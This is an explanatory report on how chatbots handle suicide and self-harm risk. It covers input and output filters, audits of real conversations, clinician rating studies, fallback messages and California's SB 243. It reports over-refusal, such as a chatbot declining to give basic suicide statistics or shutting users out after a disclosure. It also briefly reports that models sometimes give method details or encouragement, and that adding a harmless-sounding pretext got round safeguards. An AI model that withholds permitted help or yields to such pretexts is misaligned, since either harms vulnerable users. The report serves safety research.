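Like Saltz and Leibowicz, Sword Health argues that a chatbot can cause harm by withdrawing from someone in crisis. The protocol instead lets the chatbot respond to what the user wrote. The psychologists' ratings of how well the chatbot kept its connection with the user barely changed for GPT-5-chat and rose slightly for Qwen3.5-27B.

Guidance also avoids having to stop a reply that is already on screen, because the chatbot gets its instructions before it starts writing.

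The advantage of a block is that clinicians can approve the fallback message in advance, and every user receives exactly that text. A chatbot can misapply a protocol, and the psychologists still judged roughly one response in eight to be too weak, too strong or worse. Nobody has yet shown which approach is better for users, because Areias and colleagues compared the protocol with an unguided chatbot, not with a fallback message.

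A developer can use both the protocol and an output filter. The protocol would shape the reply, and the filter would then block it only if it still encouraged suicide or described a method. The filter would also cover cases in which the system detected the risk too late.

### Verily's filter for single messages

Verily's filter is also an input filter, but it reads one message at a time. A language model with detailed instructions first decides whether a message describes a crisis, then assigns it to one or more categories, such as suicide, self-harm, psychosis or abuse.

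Nelson and colleagues report that it caught 99.0% of the crises in their 1,800 simulated messages, with a false alarm rate of 0.8%. The harmless messages in that set were about topics like appointments, insurance and test results, which are easy to tell apart from a crisis. On the 794 messages from NVIDIA's dataset, it caught 98.2% of the crises, but the false alarm rate rose to 14.1%.

That difference greatly affects precision. If 2% of messages described a crisis, about 72% of the filter's alerts would be correct at the lower false alarm rate, but only 12% at the higher one. Nelson and colleagues conclude that people should review the alerts.

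Sword Health's classifier and pass-gate caught about 88% of the self-harm messages they were tested on from NVIDIA's dataset, a smaller share than Verily's system caught, but had a false alarm rate of only 1.6%. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different selections of messages, though it suggests that Verily prioritized recall and that Sword Health accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions.

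The larger difference is that Verily's filter doesn't use earlier messages in the conversation. Without them, it couldn't reliably distinguish whether "I've decided, and I feel calm about it" refers to suicide or a new job. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may do worse in longer conversations.

### SonderMind's data for checking replies

SonderMind, a company that matches people with therapists, does check the finished reply. In their talk *Evals Driven-Development*, Reed, Revere and Keller (2026) explain that separate language models check the user's message before the company's chatbot, Sonder, answers, then check Sonder's reply together with the whole conversation. Of these designs, this is the closest to an output filter that takes the user's situation into account.

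In June 2026, SonderMind (2026) published 200 test scenarios for the first check and 100 for the second, all reviewed by clinicians. The scenarios for users' messages have three possible outcomes:

- **No issue:** Sonder answers normally.
- **Show resources and continue:** the user has disclosed something serious but isn't in an active crisis.
- **Static block:** the user is in a high-risk situation and receives a fixed response.

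SonderMind disagrees with Sword Health about active crises. In those cases, Sonder shows local sources of help and stops the conversation because SonderMind believes the person needs a human. The two companies have similar aims for anything less than an active crisis. Reed and colleagues warn that an unnecessary block can feel like a door slammed in the user's face. They switched off their language models' built-in filters because the filters blocked nearly everything in the company's test data.

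The 100 scenarios for replies include diagnoses, recommendations of specific medicines and statements that make harmful behaviour seem normal. Only some concern suicide. The scenarios can reveal gaps in a filter, but 100 are too few to measure a low false alarm rate.

In one of the talk's examples, a user writes about packing a single box to find out how it would feel to be gone. The message doesn't mention suicide, but a clinician who had seen similar cases recognised it as a warning. SonderMind's clinicians mark the message at which a check should have triggered, and engineers turn their notes into tests that they run on every new version. These tests would expose the kind of late detection that Areias and colleagues found.

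After such changes, the system handled all six indirect self-harm cases correctly, up from two. Six cases is a very small sample, and the engineers may have tuned the system on those same cases. They also have to make sure that it doesn't now react to harmless mentions of packing a box. Neither the talk nor the data release gives a recall or false alarm rate for the check on replies.

### Companies testing their own systems

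All three companies evaluated their own systems. Nine of the ten researchers on Sword Health's July study work for the company, and the tenth has received a fee from it as an adviser. Most of the researchers behind Verily's filter own shares in Verily. SonderMind wrote the scenarios it uses to judge its chatbot.

Sword Health took steps to limit the bias. It paid outside psychologists by the hour, whatever their verdicts, and it published the MindGuard classifiers and test set, so anyone can repeat that test. It also released the July conversations but not that system's code, so outsiders can check the psychologists' conclusions against the transcripts but can't run the system on new patients.

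### Privacy and delay

A filter can read the whole conversation without it being stored for longer, because the chatbot already uses the earlier messages to write its reply. But more programs then receive those messages. In the July study, Sword Health ran the classifier on its own server and reached GPT-5-chat through Microsoft's cloud. In a product built the same way, an outside company's servers would process the full history of exactly those conversations that seemed to involve suicide or violence.

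The risk to privacy grows when a company keeps the text to improve its filter. SonderMind (2026) states that its published scenarios contain no client data, but that people annotate real conversations after the company has removed identifying details. Removing every such detail is hard, since a person's job, family and recent losses may be enough to identify them. But without these reviews, the company would have little chance of finding the warning signs that its filter misses.

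Unlike OpenAI's safety summaries, neither of Sword Health's systems carries a warning over to a new chat. Carrying one over would mean keeping a record, at least for a time, that someone had been suicidal.

The extra checks also take time, but Areias and colleagues didn't measure the delay or the cost. Their chatbot can't use the protocol until the classifier and the pass-gate have finished, so users whose messages raise concern wait longest. Other users wait only for the small classifier. Artificial Analysis, which worked with NVIDIA to compare guard models, notes that developers can often hide the delay from an input check by running it alongside the main model. In Sword Health's design, the chatbot could start writing an ordinary reply at once, and the application could discard it if the pass-gate confirmed a risk.

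As with checks on a streamed reply, the amount of processing grows quickly if the classifier rereads all the earlier text at each check. In a conversation of 20 exchanges with 200 tokens each, a filter that reads only the latest exchange processes 4,000 tokens in total, while one that rereads the whole conversation at every turn processes 42,000.

The delay from SonderMind's check on the finished reply is harder to hide, but the company's engineers accept the delay and cost because people use the product when they are vulnerable.

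## Harmful replies in real conversation logs

Verily, Sword Health and SonderMind tested their systems mostly on simulated or selected messages. These tests can show how a filter responds to a dangerous exchange, but not how often such exchanges occur in ordinary use. OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, but not how many replies are harmful. The largest audit of real conversations counted missing crisis resources rather than encouragement or instructions. A study that counted both encouragement and instructions used logs from people who believed a chatbot had already harmed them.

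### The audit of Ash

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Half were from September 2025 and half from December, and all came from users who had agreed to share their data for research.

Slingshot AI trained the Ash chatbot on psychotherapy data and expert examples to recognise risk and offer resources such as the 988 crisis line. Ash also has a separate input filter, in which a classifier tuned for high recall screens the user's messages and a slower language model checks the ones it flags. If the language model confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns. This monitoring is the closest Ash has to an output filter, but the audit didn't measure it separately.

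The two safeguards can catch different cases. One user had given Ash a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm. When later messages used only the code, the input filter missed them, but the chatbot recognised their meaning and gave crisis resources.

To find failures, the researchers had a language model read each conversation four times and judge whether it showed suicidal thoughts or self-injury. If the input filter had also detected the risk, the user had seen the banner, so the researchers counted the case as handled. Two psychologists reviewed the other flagged conversations, and a third settled disagreements. In September, one flag in four readings was enough to send a conversation to review. That produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so in December the researchers required three flags.

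| Stage | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge flagged a risk | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Input filter had also detected it | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Psychologists reviewed the conversation | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Chatbot gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three failures involved self-injury without suicidal intent. In one, the user referred to self-harm with an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the conversation. In another, Ash got the user to commit to contacting someone but gave no hotline. In the third, Ash calmed the user without offering resources, and the user later wrote that the urge to self-harm had passed. None of these descriptions suggests that Ash encouraged self-harm.

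#### Which denominator to use

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those, and the banner had already appeared in another 456. The chatbot was the only safeguard left in the other 80, and it failed in three of them, or 3.8%. The three failures are 0.015% of the whole sample.

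The researchers also had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the judge's or the filter's decisions. Six of the conversations (1%) involved a risk, and Ash gave crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600 conversations, the true failure rate across all conversations is probably below 0.5%. The failure rate in conversations that involve a risk is much less certain, because six successes out of six are compatible with Ash failing in as many as 46% of such conversations.

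The random sample also casts doubt on the input filter. If 1% of the 20,000 conversations involved a risk, the filter missed at least 80 of about 200 such conversations. Many of its 456 detections, which clinicians didn't review, would then have been false alarms. This estimate is very rough because it rests on six cases, but it suggests that the chatbot's own training prevented many harmful replies.

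#### What the audit could not detect

The audit measured whether users received crisis resources. A reply that described a suicide method and then gave the 988 number would have counted as a success, so the results don't measure how often Ash wrote something an output filter should block. The audit could also have missed harmful replies to users who had shown no sign of risk, because the judge checked what the user had disclosed for signs of risk.

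The judge may have missed some conversations too. It flagged all six risky conversations in the random sample, but its true recall could be as low as 54%. Allowing for this, Stamatis and colleagues estimate between three and about 5.5 failures in the full sample. They assume that Ash failed as often in conversations the judge missed as in those it flagged. But any missed conversations were probably the subtle ones, in which Ash was also more likely to fail.

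Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth has received research funding from it. The transcripts are private, so outsiders can't check the labels. Users who declined to share their data may differ from those who agreed, for instance in how distressed they were or how much they trusted the app.

### Test sets and real use

Stamatis and colleagues also ran Ash's chatbot and six general-purpose models on four published test sets. They gave the models no system prompt and switched off Ash's filter and banner. Three of the sets measure unsafe replies, and the results for Ash and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 show how much depends on the questions:

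| Test | Unsafe replies, Ash | Unsafe replies, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | 0.05% | 0% |
| Repeated attempts to obtain suicide methods over several turns | 0.09% | 0.27% |
| Ten self-harm and suicide prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate | 0.4% | 44% |
| The same ten prompts, followed by a harmless-sounding reason for asking | 10% | 54% |

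A developer who used only the first test would conclude that GPT-5.1 needed no output filter. The third test suggests that a filter would often flag replies. Part of the gap arises because the judge for the last two rows also counted replies that presented self-harm as positive or normal. The ten prompts are also a very small set. The researchers ran each one 100 times, which measures how consistently a model answers those prompts but gives little evidence of how it responds to the many other ways people ask.

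The remaining test set has 30 questions about suicide and measures how often a model answers directly. When asked how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, Ash answered directly in 7% of runs and GPT-5 in all of them. Ash answered directly in 25% of runs when asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Ash's caution may reduce harmful replies, but it also prevents useful ones, which the audit of real conversations didn't measure.

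Stamatis and colleagues conclude that test sets may misjudge how a product performs in use. That is plausible, but their study can't establish it. The tests counted harmful content from a chatbot on its own, whereas the audit counted cases where the whole product didn't provide crisis resources. They also had no real conversations with the general-purpose models, so the study can't show whether GPT-5.1's 0% or its 54% is closer to what its users received.

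### Logs from delusional spirals

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful wording in logs they collected from 19 people. These people's conversations with chatbots showed signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief that the chatbot was conscious or that the user had supernatural powers. The users, or in some cases their families, had reported psychological harm. One user died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and where the model is known, most are from conversations with GPT-4o.

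The researchers defined a reply that facilitates self-harm as one providing "methods, instructions, or encouragement that would enable the USER to self-harm". A reply can meet this definition even if the user has shown no wish to self-harm. The definition excludes discussion of other people's self-harm, text the chatbot drafts for the user to send to someone else, and advice meant only to reduce harm. This definition is close to what a suicide filter screens for, although it would exclude a farewell letter.

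A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored how well each reply matched the definition from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. The researchers counted only scores of 9 or 10, which left 106 replies classified as facilitating self-harm. When people checked ten of these, a majority agreed with the classification for only three.

If about half of all the messages were replies, 106 would be roughly one reply in 1,850. If only three in ten of the labels were correct, the rate would be closer to one in 6,200. That figure is also uncertain, because ten checked labels are too few to estimate the share of correct ones precisely.

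Harmful replies were much more common after a user mentioned suicide. Two researchers read every message that the model had labelled as suicidal and confirmed 69. Moore and colleagues estimate that a reply facilitating self-harm followed within three messages in about seven of these cases (9.9%). The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of them. The researchers didn't check every label on the replies, so the true number of harmful ones could be lower than seven.

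This sample can't provide a general base rate. People joined it because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers dropped logs without signs of delusion. One participant contributed almost a third of the messages. The harmful replies were also unevenly spread, since five of the 19 participants had at least five replies labelled as facilitating self-harm. The rate would probably be lower among ordinary users and might be higher among suicidal teenagers.

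The logs are more useful for showing what a filter would have to recognise. In the codebook's example of a harmful reply, the chatbot uses mystical language to promise the user a kind of release, without mentioning death or suicide. A classifier trained on blunt encouragement could easily miss it.

### Ratings of 30,660 replies

A larger study, *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, *JMIR Mental Health*, June 2026), measured replies to single messages. It used 2,044 messages from 12 public datasets, including forum posts, counselling transcripts and synthetic conversations. About 60% of the messages showed no crisis, 380 expressed suicidal thoughts and 139 concerned self-harm.

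Five models answered each message three times. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then rated every reply three times on a scale from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). A reply counted as harmful only if all three ratings were 1.

| Model | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | No more than 1.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
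| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of messages. The same models would have had higher rates on a dataset with fewer harmless messages, and would presumably have much lower rates on the messages of a typical general-purpose chatbot.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues also use a broader definition of harm than a filter does. Their rating guide includes encouragement and details of methods, as well as replies that dismiss the user's distress or ignore signs that the user may be a child. The judge model's ratings came within one point of a human expert's 84% of the time, while two experts came within one point of each other 95% of the time. Some of the replies the judge rated came from the same model.

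Many of the worst replies came after indirect questions or requests for information. In one case, Llama 4 Scout answered a question about overdoses with specific amounts for several common medicines. Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Scout often began with a brief warning and then gave detailed instructions. An output filter could catch such replies if it doesn't treat the opening warning as a sign that the reply is safe.

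Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest adding specialised models or moderation modules, alongside the chatbot or before it, to detect high-risk situations and trigger a response. This sounds more like an input filter than a check on the finished reply. They didn't test such a layer, so their study is better evidence that one is needed than that any particular design works.

#### Fewer harmful replies than weak ones

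*Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 papers and found few overtly harmful replies under standard conditions, but deliberate attempts to get round a chatbot's safeguards easily produced problematic ones. Chatbots did worst when the risk was ambiguous or moderate, often failing to recognise it or to refer the user to a person. None suggested unprompted that the user limit access to firearms, medicines or other lethal means.

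The review therefore suggests that a filter for encouragement and instructions addresses the rarer, more dangerous failures but would let through most of the weak replies. Kelly and colleagues reviewed papers dated no later than December 2025, and newer models may make a different mix of errors.

### How many conversations a test needs

To measure the share of harmful replies that a filter misses, testers first have to find enough harmful replies. Suppose they draw replies at random, before filtering, and want to estimate recall to within a margin *d*. If *r* is the expected recall and *b* the base rate, they need about

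$$N \approx \frac{1.96^2\, r(1-r)}{d^2\, b}$$

replies for a 95% confidence interval. For a filter with a recall of about 90% and a margin of five percentage points, this means finding about 138 harmful replies. The number of replies that people must read to find them depends on the base rate:

| Source of the base rate | Harmful replies | Replies to read |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast answering self-harm messages | 17.5% | About 790 |
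| GPT-5 nano answering all the test messages | 0.26% | About 53,000 |
| Delusional-spiral logs, all machine labels | 1 in 1,850 | About 255,000 |
| The same logs, if three in ten labels are correct | 1 in 6,200 | About 850,000 |
| Invented stream with 100 harmful replies in a million | 1 in 10,000 | About 1.4 million |

At ten replies per conversation, the last row comes to about 140,000 conversations, seven times as many as in the Ash audit. A sample of 20,000 such conversations would contain only about 20 harmful replies. If the filter caught 18 of them, its true recall could be from about 68% to 99%. Real samples would need to be even larger, because harmful replies tend to cluster in a few people's conversations, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

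Testers could save work by copying the Ash audit, with a language model screening the replies that the filter released and clinicians reading only those it flags. This is a good way to find misses, but it can't measure recall by itself, because the model and the filter may miss the same replies. To check for that, reviewers would have to read a random sample of the replies that both released. In the invented stream, a filter with 90% recall misses ten harmful replies in a million. To show that no more than ten in a million remained, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 released replies and find nothing harmful. If they read only 600 and found nothing harmful, there could still be 5,000 harmful replies in a million.

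As with Mila's guardrail, it is more practical to focus on replies to messages that show signs of risk. If 1% of those replies were harmful, a sample of about 14,000 would be enough to estimate the filter's recall to within five percentage points. The result would apply only to users whose risk was visible, so testers would still need a separate sample of ordinary-looking conversations, where the filter's misses are hardest to find.

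## What a user at risk receives when a reply is withheld

When a filter blocks a reply, the user is still waiting for an answer and receives a fallback message instead. In the earlier example of a million replies, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, roughly eleven of every twelve fallback messages would replace a reply that was fine.

False alarms can also be frequent in conversations about mental health. The small model that Kim and colleagues trained caught 51% of the harmful material in counselling transcripts. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless material correctly passed, was only 58%, so it must have flagged about 35% of the harmless material. If it did as badly on a chatbot's replies, an application that blocked everything it flagged would replace about one harmless reply in three.

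### How one chatbot's replies changed as users disclosed more risk

The most detailed evidence on how a chatbot withdraws from a user at risk comes from UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, and Sentio University, which trains therapists. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) examined the behaviour of OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, rather than that of an added filter.

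The researchers took seven risk factors from a review of 50 years of suicide research: a past psychiatric hospital stay, a past suicide attempt, past suicidal thoughts, past self-injury without suicidal intent, stressful events, hopelessness and a diagnosis of depression. They wrote statements expressing these factors and randomized the order for each of five fictional clients, so that the same factor didn't always come last.

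In July 2025, 43 therapists and trainees played the clients. They put each statement into their own words, sent it to the chatbot and checked the reply for five elements before sending the next statement. This produced 829 rated replies.

| Element of the reply | How often it appeared |
|---|---|
| Empathy or concern | Nearly always |
| General encouragement to seek support | Nearly always |
| A specific resource, such as a named crisis line | 41% of replies |
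| Direct recognition of the risk | On the first turn, 85% after past self-injury but 27% after past suicidal thoughts |
| An invitation to keep talking about the concern | 14% of replies |

Invitations became rarer as the clients disclosed more. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% if it was the client's first message and 0.8% if it was the seventh. But the odds of recognizing risk rose by 62% about every two turns, which would raise a 27% chance to about 37%.

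Sentio University's *New Sentio Research*, a summary of the study, describes a model that says something kind "and then closes the door". The phrase is a little strong, because the therapists could always send another message and get a full reply.

The design also can't show that disclosure caused the change. Each message added a risk factor, so the disclosed risk increased as the conversation got longer. The model might offer fewer invitations late in any conversation, and a comparison with seven harmless messages would help to settle this. Only one person rated each reply, and the study covered one model from early 2025. Newer chatbots may do better. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, describes significant improvements in how they respond to explicit disclosures by simulated young users.

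### What the study suggests for fallback messages

A developer can use the five elements as a checklist. A prepared message can name the concern, show some warmth, give a crisis line and invite the user to continue, and it will do so every time. In that respect, it could easily be better than OLMo's replies.

However, the message must not invite the user to keep talking if the application will then lock them out. The chatbot Clare, for example, directs users to hotlines and blocks them from further use if it detects suicidality or severe distress, according to *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, a study of its users.

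A filter is likely to act more often late in a long conversation, when the user has disclosed the most, so the user may get the same replacement message three times in ten minutes. A developer could prepare several versions and have the later ones acknowledge that the user has already seen the crisis line number.

The application should also add the fallback message to the chatbot's conversation history. Otherwise, if the user answers "I'm not calling them", the history won't show who "them" refers to.

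These are inferences from a study in which nobody received a fallback message. Judd and colleagues compared the replies with clinical guidelines and didn't measure the effect on people at risk. In clinical settings, asking directly about suicide doesn't appear to cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. That is a reason to let users keep discussing the subject, but the finding may not apply to chatbots.

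### Firm stops and repeated scripts

The argument for blocking a reply outright is strongest when the reply contains instructions. In Psychiatric Times' *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025), the clinical psychologist Ursula Whiteside says that reducing access to a person's preferred method is among the most effective ways to prevent suicide, and that chatbots must block that access every time. She describes an acute crisis as tunnel vision that may ease within days or even hours. If so, withholding instructions can help even if the person could eventually find them elsewhere.

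Whiteside also wants hard stops on encouragement and on language that romanticises death. A chatbot that has been agreeable for months can make a suicide plan seem reasonable.

*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) argues that some chatbots limit their developers' liability by offering people in crisis little more than a standard referral. A teenager talking about distress for the first time may find this invalidating and be less willing to try again. The article does not report an experiment. Several of its authors have worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and one of their proposals is legal protection for developers who follow agreed guidelines.

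For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues surveyed 53 US adults who had used a chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had consistently recommended one. One person became frustrated by the repeated referrals and went to sleep. But 60% took some other positive step, such as using a coping skill, seeking professional care or talking to a friend.

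This doesn't show that referrals are useless. Only four of the 53 had turned to the chatbot while actively suicidal, and over half had never tried a helpline. Low uptake also occurs outside chatbots. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 3,800 people a month take a test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website, and 70% score high, but fewer than 10% go to the page about contacting the helpline. A helpline number can still help the few who call it, but it shouldn't be the whole reply.

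*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals about how refusals feel, and interviewed 16 of them. Some users said they felt ashamed, angry or as if they had lost a friend. One clinician worried that a bare crisis number could make users feel that the chatbot was "hanging up on them". The clinicians still generally favoured referral to a person, because they considered a chatbot's reply in a crisis too unpredictable. One user who had been angry at the time later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help.

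Users rated refusals 3.64 on average and professionals rated them 4.07, both close to neutral on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The examples came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences, and several of the refusals discussed in the interviews were unrelated to suicide.

Whiteside disagrees with Tang and colleagues less than it seems. Whiteside wants the chatbot to guide people towards human support after a hard stop, and Tang and colleagues found that users could accept a limit more easily if the chatbot didn't blame them for reaching it.

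### One flagged reply, four responses

Suppose a user writes, "I keep thinking my family would be better off without me. I can't say that to my sister." The chatbot's candidate reply is, "I'm glad you could say it here. Are you thinking about ending your life? We could also work out what you might tell your sister."

This is a good reply, but a filter flags it because of the words "ending your life". The application could respond in four ways:

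| Response | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Fixed crisis message | "I can't help with this. If you might hurt yourself, call or text 988 at any time." |
| Appended referral | The original reply, followed by "You can also call or text 988 at any time." |
| Regenerated reply | "I'm concerned about you, and it sounds painful to feel like a burden. You can call or text 988 now. Are you safe, and could your sister be with you?" |
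| Handover to a person | "Someone from our team will call you soon. You can call or text 988 while you wait." |

None of the studies discussed here compares all four with people at risk, so the evidence for each comes from a different setting.

#### Fixed crisis message

In the example, the fixed message replaces the question about suicide and the offer to help with the sister. It also suggests that the user did something wrong by answering honestly. A better version would begin, "I'm glad you told me. I may not get this right, so I'd like you to have a person to talk to as well."

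A fixed message is predictable, appears at once and can't contain a suicide method, so it is a sensible choice when the filter rates the reply as very likely to give instructions, or when every other response fails.

The surveys by Ajmani et al. and Tang et al. are the closest evidence on how people react to such messages, although the chatbots themselves probably wrote many of the referrals and refusals. Neither study randomly assigned people to different wordings, so it isn't known how much a warmer version would help.

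#### Appended referral

Appending works best in the example because the original reply was good. The user keeps the question and the offer, and gets a crisis line number. If the chatbot had agreed that the family would be better off, appending would leave that sentence on the screen, so it suits only replies that are harmless or merely incomplete.

The Irvine system already adds a referral when a reply lacks one. Its researchers tested whether the rules worked as intended but did not test how users reacted. The referral can also be wrong for the person who receives it. One user in Tang and colleagues' study avoided 988 because she feared a police welfare check and had felt that an earlier call invaded her privacy. A clinician in the same study suggested asking the person which of two services they would rather use.

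The helpline number must also work where the user lives. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes local helplines that users can reach through one-click messages. Clicking takes less effort than copying a number from the end of a paragraph.

#### Regenerated reply

A regenerated reply can respond to what the user wrote. The version in the table, for example, mentions the sister. But the user has to wait for it, and a filter triggered by the words "ending your life" may well block a second good reply for the same reason.

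*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, October 2026) tested what instructions a chatbot needs. The researchers gave eight models 3,247 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Each model answered with no extra help, with labels describing the post's content, with a protocol developed with clinicians, and with both the labels and the protocol. Another language model, GPT-5 nano, judged whether each reply engaged with the person and whether it had any of 29 faults, such as ignoring distress or giving false information.

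These are the results for three of the models on the posts from Reddit:

| Model | Measure | No extra help | Labels only | Protocol only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Refused or didn't engage | 21.5% | 18.6% | 10.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | At least one fault | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refused or didn't engage | 12.9% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | At least one fault | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% |
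| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Refused or didn't engage | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | At least one fault | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% |

With labels alone, Llama almost stopped refusing, but more of its replies had faults. On one dataset, Gemma 3 gave false information in 63.2% of replies when it had the label, up from 13.6%. Across the models, such errors included irrelevant sources of help and needless escalation. A developer who regenerates a reply by telling the chatbot only that the conversation involves suicide could therefore make it worse, so the instructions also have to explain how to answer.

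Goel and colleagues then examined the internal activity of two of the models to find the cause of the refusals. They used examples unrelated to suicide to identify a pattern of activity linked to refusing harmful requests in general. When they removed this pattern from Llama, refusals fell from 34.0% to 0.3% on a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many that the model had refused, but faulty replies rose from 48.2% to 71.9%. The models seem to treat some disclosures of distress much like dangerous requests, but stopping the refusals doesn't by itself produce good replies.

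The protocol's large effect may be partly due to how little it lets the chatbot say. In a crisis, the reply should be under about 150 words, state concern, acknowledge the distress, give 911 and 988, suggest contacting a trusted person and ask whether the user is safe. The protocol forbids general advice and coping exercises. A short reply with no general advice has few opportunities for error and is close to a fixed crisis message with a personal sentence added.

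The models also received the protocol before they wrote anything, as in Sword Health's system, and they answered only single posts. In a product, a model would write a new reply after the filter rejected its previous one, possibly late in a long conversation.

#### Handover to a person

A person can ask follow-up questions, notice hesitation and arrange help, but only if someone is available and the user responds.

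*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a test of handover from the mental health chatbot Sona to clinicians. If a user reported suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire, the app showed crisis resources and a message that a team member would be in touch, and it alerted clinicians. In a second phase, a language model also screened each conversation after it ended and could raise an alert.

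| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the screening | 624 | 650 |
| People who triggered an alert | 81 | 172 |
| Average time until clinicians began trying to make contact | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| People whom clinicians reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |

The clinicians responded quickly but did not reach most of the people who triggered an alert. The participants were research volunteers who knew someone might call, so users of an ordinary app might be even harder to reach. By July, the team had extended its coverage to 24 hours a day, but only five days a week. Only 50 of the 284 alerts in the second phase came from conversations, so the study is a better test of outreach after a questionnaire than of a handover during a chat.

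ChatGPT can instead involve someone the user already knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults, who choose a friend, relative or carer in advance. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and decide whether to send the contact a short alert that leaves out the chat. The announcement includes no results.

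Even an hour is a long time in a crisis, so the user needs a good reply in the meantime. The choice of contact can also be awkward. In the example, the trusted contact might well be the sister, whom the user has just said they can't tell. The warning gives them a chance to speak to her first, but it could also lead them to say less to the chatbot next time.

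## California's law on suicide content from companion chatbots

California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. Since January 1, 2026, it has required the companies that offer them to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. Companies still choose what a filter checks, where to set its threshold and, for the most part, what the user receives instead of a blocked reply.

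### Which chatbots the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across interactions. An operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California, so the law also covers companies based elsewhere.

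The law excludes three kinds of product:

- bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations, productivity or technical help
- video game characters that can talk only about the game, and not about mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that don't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke an emotional response

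The law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, not by how a company markets it. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) concludes that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected to this breadth while the bill was before the legislature, asking whether a chatbot that runs a mock job interview is meeting a user's social needs.

ChatGPT seems to fit the definition because it can remember earlier chats and some people confide in it. The exclusion for productivity tools covers only bots with no other use. But the statute doesn't name any products. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), an analysis prepared for the final debate, contrasts "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with apps marketed as companions.

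### What an operator has to do

These duties apply to users of all ages:

| Duty | What the statute requires | From |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | The operator must have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content to the user"; without one, it can't offer the chatbot at all | January 1, 2026 |
| Crisis referral | The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm | January 1, 2026 |
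| Publication | The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website | January 1, 2026 |
| Annual report | The operator must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referral notifications it issued in the previous calendar year, and describe its protocols | July 1, 2027 |

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, attorney's fees and either their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

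The first annual reports will cover 2026, so operators needed to start counting referrals on the day the law took effect. Bass, Berry & Sims' *California Companion Chatbot Bill* warns operators that they will need logs to do this and may have to change their supplier contracts.

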